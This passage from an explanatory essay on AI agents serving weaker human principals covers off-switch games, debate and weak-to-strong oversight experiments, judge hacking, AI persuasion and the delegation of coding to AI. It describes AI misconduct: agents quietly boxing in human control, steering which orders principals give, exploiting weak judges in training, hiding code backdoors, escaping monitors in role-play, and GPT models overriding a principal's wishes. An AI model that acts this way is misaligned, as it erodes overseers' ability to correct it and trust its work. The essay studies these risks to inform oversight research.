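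The robot and the operator can solve this by agreeing beforehand that the robot will ask only when it knows of a hazard. A question then signals a hazard, so the operator can stop the robot without understanding brackets. Tong calculates that this policy is worth 96 more on average than never asking. The operator might also learn from experience that she had been too trusting, but several stacks could fall first. Tong notes that a chief executive who cannot read code is in the same position when an AI agent finds a hidden fault in a change it is about to make.

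Part of the problem comes from the rules of Tong's game, in which the robot must either carry out the planned action or ask. In the original off-switch game, the robot could also switch itself off. A practical lesson is that a loyal agent should be able to decline a task it knows is harmful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Earlier definitions required that an agent neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, but this paper drops the ban on causing it, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

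Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, had already studied a repeated version, in which the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that, under certain conditions, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. The main condition is that the two players' incentives follow a shared function, which rises by the same amount as either player gains by changing its own behaviour. Another is that asking burdens the agent.

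In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava, with an overseer who didn't know its destination and picked random moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer near the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without a safety violation. This is encouraging because a fairly ignorant overseer was enough. But the overseer could recognise lava, and the theorem assumes much of the loyalty that developers would have to create. Overman and Bayati reasonably present their conditions as a specification for designers to meet.

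Other recent work makes the original result look less secure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is fallible, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though this uncertainty alone may not be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human who cannot distinguish options of similar value. If she cannot detect differences smaller than 5, a robot that is certain an action is worth 3 does better not to ask her.

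*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might doubt that it would learn what the human really prefers. This doubt can be reasonable. If the demented king orders a war because his general spoke to him last, the order reveals more about the general's preferences than about the king's.

### The Queen's Dilemma

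An agent can also make its principal's decisions unimportant without taking away her right to make them. The Queen's Dilemma, a thought experiment, illustrates this with a chess game. An AI plays White, while a human and another AI play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only when she rolls a six on a die. Her AI partner makes all the other moves and may move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between them, since an AI system can make many decisions in the time a person needs for one.

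The human tells her partner to win above all else. The partner is a much better player and knows that her moves are usually mistakes, so it may arrange the other pieces to leave the queen nowhere harmful to go. The human can still make any legal move when she rolls a six, but her moves no longer affect the game. The partner has left her with only nominal control by following her instruction to win.

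One objection is that she wants both to play and to win. If so, her partner isn't serving her perfectly, because her instruction left out part of what she wanted. Suppose Black would win 90 per cent of games if the AI played alone, 70 per cent if the human moved the queen freely, and 80 per cent if the AI boxed the queen in. Boxing the queen in lowers the AI's chances from 90 per cent because it then has less use of its best piece. An agent that cares only about winning will still box the queen in, since the alternative is letting the human move it freely. If she would give up more than ten percentage points for the chance to play properly, a truly loyal partner would leave the queen free.

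The objection shows that the dilemma depends on a badly stated goal, but the right goal is still hard to state. A partner that knew exactly how much she enjoyed playing could give her just enough freedom to feel involved and arrange the board so that her mistakes do as little harm as possible. Some people would be happy with that, but others would feel cheated if they found out, because they wanted their decisions to matter.

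The human also has some bargaining power. She could threaten to play badly on purpose whenever she rolls a six unless her partner gives her more room. The threat works only while the queen can still do damage, so a partner that expected the threat would have a reason to box the queen in sooner.

Outside chess, there is a more practical reason to leave the queen free. Nobody can be sure that an AI system is perfectly loyal, and the human's occasional move may be the only chance to correct it. A system that treats human intervention as a source of errors, and quietly arranges its work to reduce those errors, removes that protection even if it is loyal. Someone checking its record would see fewer and fewer harmful interventions and might conclude that the partnership was going well.

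### Humans who work for ants

The queen's owner at least knows the rules of chess, but the computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a principal whose concepts are too poor for the task. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes a series of short memoirs by those humans. He assumes throughout that the humans follow their instructions faithfully, and asks whether the ants would be well served.

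In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. These are jobs that ants can understand and want done. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because nobody asked them to, and they go on building bridges while the colonies collapse. This hardly troubles them, since they are still doing their jobs well. Their principals, the ants, get what they ask for, but they cannot ask for medicine because they do not know it exists.

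In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom to find their own methods, and this leads to a different failure. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. People who write about AI often warn of badly chosen rewards, but a careful designer could have foreseen most of their examples.

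The next memoirs describe limits on the humans meant to prevent such surprises. In one, the humans may study freely but may help the ants only by giving them information. They can tell the ants where food is, and sometimes where a predator is, but cannot explain a fungal infection. Conitzer compares this with proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In another, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. They may not use an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand what it was, and many colonies die.

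These restrictions resemble real safety proposals, such as a rule that an AI may take only actions its overseers understand. That rule would forbid the anteater farms, but it would also forbid the drug, and the ants can't tell the two apart. A weak principal who can't evaluate unfamiliar methods has to either forbid all of them or trust the agent to choose.

In a later memoir, the humans have great freedom but may not change anything the ants hold sacred, above all the ant hill. The humans fill other planets with laboratories for protecting ants, and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants survive, and they might have liked to spread to other planets. But they remain on Earth, because living in space would require a slightly different kind of hill, which their instructions don't allow.

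In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they could understand everything that humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, though not unanimously, that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The Council is the extreme version of the loyal robot that infers its owner's preferences, though the robot could at least learn from her orders. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what an ant would want to do about relativity, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure, that choice would reflect human ideas more than the ants' own.

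The memoirs are persuasive about the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they may exaggerate how little a weak principal can say. Ants that could give orders could presumably also notice that ants were dying. An instruction to keep the colonies alive without doing anything that kills ants would permit the drug and forbid the farms. People can specify outcomes like these for AI systems too, and can check many of them without understanding the methods. This is harder for harms that appear late or that people have no words for, but there are fewer of these than the memoirs suggest.

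The comparison also depends on the size of the gap. People have language and science, and can learn new ideas when someone explains them. Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that people will eventually be able to understand everything important. He mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. But physicists use the theory very successfully without an intuitive picture of it, so the example also gives some support to the opposite view.

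He thinks much of the present research may still suit more modest systems, such as an AI that is far faster than people or far better at engineering but no wiser in general. If an AI really were to us as we are to ants, he thinks developers would face some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a more intelligent being could discover. If there are, people might feel safer leaving decisions to the AI, though they could dislike what it discovers.

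### An agent that never refuses

The examples so far make a case for agents that sometimes overrule their principals. Principals can also be foolish or cruel, which makes an agent that always obeys them dangerous in a different way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that lets legitimate principals correct it from a submissive one that follows every instruction, including malicious ones. According to the paper, designing agents that accept legitimate authority and still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem.

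Supporters of unconditional deference start from the fact that nobody can yet verify an AI system's values. An agent that is allowed to resist whenever it is convinced its principal is wrong is safe only if its convictions are sound. If training gave it a mistaken idea of human welfare, it would resist the correction it needed. Outsiders can also exploit exceptions to deference, because anyone who wants the agent to disobey its owner need only persuade it that the owner is acting illegitimately.

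This problem is worse when emergencies are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is terrible and the agent always recognises it, but also mistakes one ordinary order in 1,000 for a terrible one. Out of 10,000 orders, it will flag the terrible one and about ten ordinary ones. Those ten mistakes cause some inconvenience if the agent responds by declining the task, but could do a great deal of harm if it responds by locking its owner out of her accounts.

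The case against unconditional deference is largely about power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. An army of perfectly obedient machines would remove that check. Christian VII's courtiers exploited unconditional obedience to the king, and an agent that obeyed only George III would have blocked the regency.

Unlimited obedience may not guarantee real control either. An agent that must follow every order but has its own preferences could influence which orders it gets, by presenting some options more attractively than others until its principal asks for what it already wanted to do. It would have obeyed her every time, and she would believe the decisions were hers. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that wants only what she wants, but developers cannot be sure they have built one.

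An AI could be wise enough to recognise a tyrant's orders without being wise enough to govern. A bookkeeper can refuse to falsify the accounts without being able to run the company, and refusing a massacre requires much less judgment than deciding a country's budget. The ability to refuse such orders therefore does not by itself make human principals unnecessary, although some critics argue that it would. A more moderate proposal is that an agent should accept only the corrections that its designers would have approved if they had been well informed. But the agent would have to judge this itself, so if it misunderstood their wishes, it could wrongly reject a correction on their behalf.

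### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers have adopted a compromise in their published rules, which allow a model to refuse some work but not to resist people who want to stop or change the model.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is the most explicit about human oversight. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight during the current period of AI development, and to put this above even its broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in anything it finds seriously wrong, even at Anthropic's request. But it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's main reason is the insurance argument that training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without knowing it.

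The constitution also covers malevolent principals. Claude must never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that people at Anthropic are evading the company's official procedures, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive or sabotage them, or resist being shut down.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on rank. In its chain of command, the company's rules take priority over instructions from developers who build on its models, which take priority over requests from users. Neither developers nor users can override the most basic rules, such as the one against helping to build weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue goals of their own, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown.

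Both companies let a model decline to act, which is choosing 0 in the off-switch game. They also require it to let people stop it, and forbid it to act against that decision. If the model or its principal is wrong, usually some useful work doesn't get done. This approach is sensible for most tasks because people can try again later. It does more harm when inaction is dangerous, as it was for Austria's government in 1848 and for the ants who needed a drug they could not understand.

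The rules offer less protection against whoever controls the training. If a model refuses to help a tyrant but doesn't resist retraining, his obvious next step is to train it until it stops refusing. He would need time, equipment and skilled staff, and some of the staff might object or tell the public. These obstacles protect people only if others can find out what he is doing and stop him.

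## Experiments with weak supervisors and stronger models

Even a loyal agent should defer only to a judge who is reliable enough, so it matters how reliable weak judges are. Researchers can measure this in experiments where a person without expertise or a less capable AI model stands in for the weak principal, and a much more capable model stands in for the agent. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the weak judge reaches the wrong one.

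### Two sides before one judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge may only need to check what each side says about the other, like the child with Karnofsky's job applicants. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The judge in consultancy is in roughly the same position as someone who asks a chatbot for advice.

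Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each subject, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject.

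Debate, in which people heard from opposing advocates, raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, in which they heard from a single advocate, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a statistically significant change.

But the judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, and a coin toss would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. Their error rate is also well above the 30 per cent limit for the robot that was 70 per cent sure of itself. The result rests on only about a hundred people, whom Carro and colleagues chose partly because they were wrong at the start.

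AI judges did not reliably benefit from reading debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates.

Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. Weighted voting among people did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Panels of AI judges did not improve accuracy significantly, even with more members. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority. In more varied panels, those in a mistaken minority gave up their answer more often, so a principal who wants a panel of AI judges should choose different models.

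### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution, which a second copy was free to agree with or object to. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In many other debate experiments, researchers assign one side an answer it may believe is false, which is somewhat artificial.

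The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
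| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The first and third pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, about nine points, but only the first judge benefited, so the gap does not explain these results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of treating it as one more opinion. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through it.

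In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the work far less often after the critic had given its review. A human principal could easily check less too, because another system has already reviewed the work.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more correct ones. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good objection may be enough. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, their rule suggests that testing a critic on problems with known answers before relying on it would be an easy precaution.

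Very weak judges may do better if the stronger systems cooperate rather than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. A weak judge may find an agreed chain of steps easier to follow than a clever argument. However, the comparison used only one pair of consultants, and consultants who cooperate could agree on a mistake.

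Researchers had disagreed about debate because earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy, but it reliably beat a judge working alone only when the judge lacked information that the debaters had.

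Some of Khan's gain therefore probably came from debaters quoting the hidden story rather than from better reasoning by the judges. The 2026 experiments mostly support Kenton's more cautious result. They also show that debate can help a judge who sees everything, if the critic is good and the judge checks the critic's claims.

### Training on a weak judge's verdicts

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to check a single answer, but not to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well. If the judge approves a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will tend to produce more of them, which researchers call judge hacking. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers it will later have to score.

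*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using other AI models as judges. It concludes that training easily exploits these judges. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, with no strange symbols or trick phrases that a filter could catch. This is discouraging because school mathematics should be one of the easier subjects to judge.

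Adding a critic seems to reduce a model's exploitation of the judge during training, but does not eliminate it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues study a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in which one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies and a judge decides. They describe their results as the first evidence that debate training produces less exploitation of the judge than the usual one-sided method. But they also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

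### Weak teachers and strong pupils

A weak principal can also teach a stronger model by giving it example answers, and the model often does not copy every mistake in them. For example, a teacher might label film reviews as positive or negative and get 20 per cent wrong at random. A large model already has a good idea of what a positive review is, and most of the labels fit that idea, so the model may learn it and ignore the errors. But if the teacher always misreads sarcasm, the model may learn to misread it too.

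The standard experiment uses three models, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, and it becomes the teacher. They train a large model on the teacher's answers. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered is

(pupil − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

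where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the pupil 75 and the ceiling is 90, the pupil has recovered half of the gap. A value of 1 would mean that the weak teacher did no harm, and a negative value means that the pupil did worse than its teacher.

Negative values occurred in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which tested material that differed from what the teacher had learned on. The pupil did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of photo corruption. This is worrying for a weak principal because she can label only the problems she understands, but she wants the agent to work on ones she doesn't.

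*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and pupil were closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. The paper also suggests that larger pupils make better use of weak teaching, but its example also changes the teacher's size, so it cannot separate the two effects.

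Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of work in 2023. When they trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the weaker model. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, training on the weaker model's labels alone recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

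Later work has confirmed that a model can outperform its weaker supervisor, but not that it can do so on unfamiliar material. The poor result on people's preferences matters most for a principal, because her preferences are what she most needs to convey. The confidence method is also risky because it trains a model to overrule its supervisor, perhaps even about what the supervisor wants.

### How success falls as the gap widens

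Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the relation between the capability gap and successful oversight. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the usually stronger system that tries to defeat it. They score both with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If the Guard has score *G* and the Houdini has *H*, the Guard wins with probability

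1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with an equal score wins half the time. One that is 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9 per cent.

Each model gets separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game, and a general score from a public website where people vote on which model answered better. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Models too weak to understand the game all play equally badly. Above that level, skill rises steadily with general ability until the model plays perfectly, after which further ability makes no difference.

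They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves a total of 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose. The results roughly followed the three stages, because models that had found this strategy could not improve. Greater general ability therefore helps the stronger side only as far as the task lets it use that ability.

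The four main games resemble real oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. The last column of the table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

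| Game | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. More encouragingly, better judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at beating a given judge, presumably because their opponents were stronger too.

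Backdoor Code has the worst trend for an overseer, but Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were only more likely to write a fault that worked, not better at hiding it. The Guards also started with an advantage, since even the strongest Houdinis hardly beat the weakest Guards more than half the time.

A weak overseer might do better by checking a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Under the paper's formula, this works only if Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of the same general ability. Suppose the total gap is 1,000 points, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role.

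| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step of 1,000 | Five steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 400 points | 3% | 25% |

The chain raises the chance of success about eightfold with the advantage but lowers it without the advantage, because every step has to succeed and the Guard is at a disadvantage in each one. Even the highest calculated success rate means failure three times out of four. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though a flaw that the first overseer misses may corrupt every later step.

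Engels and colleagues used now-old models and told some of them to play the villain. Their exact percentages are a poor forecast because a model that escapes in a role-play may not be able to escape in reality. Later experiments support the broader finding that the task matters as much as the capability gap, since Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that benefited differed from the others in skill at checking rather than skill at solving.

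### Proofs that a machine can check

A weak principal is in the best position when the work is hard to produce but easy to check. Finding two large prime numbers from their product can be practically impossible, but a computer can check an answer in an instant by multiplying them. A mathematical proof can also be easy to check if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, where a program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program doesn't require any insight into the problem, and a more capable prover can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the software has a bug.

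On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

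Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that ruined its main argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs.

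That is expected if formal checking works, but a single mistake doesn't establish an error rate for the rest. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proofs.

Experts have trouble checking those manuscripts. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, thought seven were relevant and found only one with formal verification. A specialist who spent a week checking each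 of 200 unverified results would need about four years, while the model took a few hours to produce each one.

In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems to a challenge called First Proof. It said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI model revises proof claim* that, after expert review, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right. An attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. If the model's developers could not tell whether a proof was right, other users have little chance of doing so without an expert or a formal proof.

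Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but the principal still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. If a careless definition counted every number above 1 as prime, Lean would accept a very short proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Catching such an error requires someone to read the statement and the definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

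Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related problem with OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper it came with. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. But a mathematician who trusted the paper because the code ran without errors would have relied on a text that nobody had checked.

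Formal proof is practical, at least for an AI. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. A principal could reasonably refuse to look at a result until the agent has supplied a checkable version. Alex Townsend of Cornell University similarly said of the October release that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

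Not all of mathematics is in this position yet. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, but withheld the 1,147-page document while five physicists considered what to do with it. Outside mathematics, very little work has an equivalent of Lean. Software tests come closest, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. In Engels and colleagues' experiment, the hidden faults had to pass the program's original tests, and they often did.

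### A principal who can be talked round

People can be persuaded, unlike the proof checker Lean. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

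| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

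The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

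Accuracy mattered much less, with false claims about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. This is the most serious finding for a weak principal, because she has to judge the agent's work partly by what the agent tells her about it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers who had raised money for the charity professionally increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the effect extends beyond survey answers to real donations, though the sums were small.

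Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A voter has months to reconsider before an election, but a manager who approves a payment at the end of a conversation has already acted, and changing their mind later may not get the money back.

Policy questions seldom have a right answer, so the experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, not how often they ended up wrong. Participants were also strangers to the AI and had no particular reason to be suspicious. A principal who knows that an agent wants her approval might be more careful. The result with the slower AI suggests that she could also protect herself by demanding short reports and taking time over them. Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words a turn, which may partly explain why debate helped their human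 judges.

### Instructed models and known answers

In most of these experiments, the weak supervisor did not face an agent with its own reasons to deceive. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater the false statement, and Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to defeat the Guards. Elasky's proposers argued for answers they had produced themselves, and the strong models in weak-to-strong training learned from the labels they were given.

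An agent with its own aims could be hard to judge because it might tell the judge what the judge wants to hear. Two such agents might also cooperate against the judge, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of debate assumes this does not happen. But the tests could also be too pessimistic in places, because a debater that has to defend a falsehood will mislead a judge more often than a model that usually tries to be right.

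One older experiment did set the agent's values against its principal's. In *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and both models overrode what the principal wanted. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to differences in what the principal and agent knew, much as economists expect of an agent with private information. GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values it learned in training.

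These models are long out of date, so the results may not hold for current ones. But Phelps and Ranson identified a conflict that better judging alone would not settle. An agent may override its user because it is following the priorities of the company that trained it.

The experiments also need an answer key to score the judges. This favours questions that are already settled, such as facts about aircraft or the correctness of programs with a complete set of tests. A principal most needs help with unsettled questions, where the stronger system may be the only source of the answer. Researchers could get closer to that situation by asking judges to make forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

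## AI companies directing their own agents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic run their agents on machines they control, can retrain the models, and employ many of the people who understand those models best. If any principal can keep real authority over AI agents, these companies should be able to. In 2026 they delegated much more of their own work to agents, learned late about some of what the agents had done, and several times stopped work because of it.

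### How much work the companies delegate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

These figures measure how much code Claude writes, not how many decisions it makes. An engineer who plans a program in detail and has Claude write it out adds as much to the total as one who asks for a faster program and accepts whatever comes back. A second measure reflects delegation more closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale devised by the research organisation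 Epoch AI. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work.

Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and it acknowledged in September that it had used its own models for the ratings. It was also preparing to go public, so it had a commercial reason to present Claude as productive. The direction of change is more believable than the exact percentages, because OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

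The person who supervises work that Claude leads keeps formal authority over it, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, nothing in the definition requires her to understand what she approves. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they have no idea why. Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming agent Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic on its third step, where people manage by exception. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and other agents start most of them.

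A few remarks from employees don't establish how common this is. But these employees have more expertise than almost any customer, so customers are unlikely to follow the agents' work any better.

### How much people can review

Agents can write code faster than people can read it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which sees this as a case of Amdahl's law, where speeding up one stage of a process leaves the next slowest stage as the limit. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 of review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 30. Even instant writing would leave the 20 hours of review, so a company that wants to go below that has to shorten the review or give it to a machine.

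*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company that handed much of its reviewing to machines. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.

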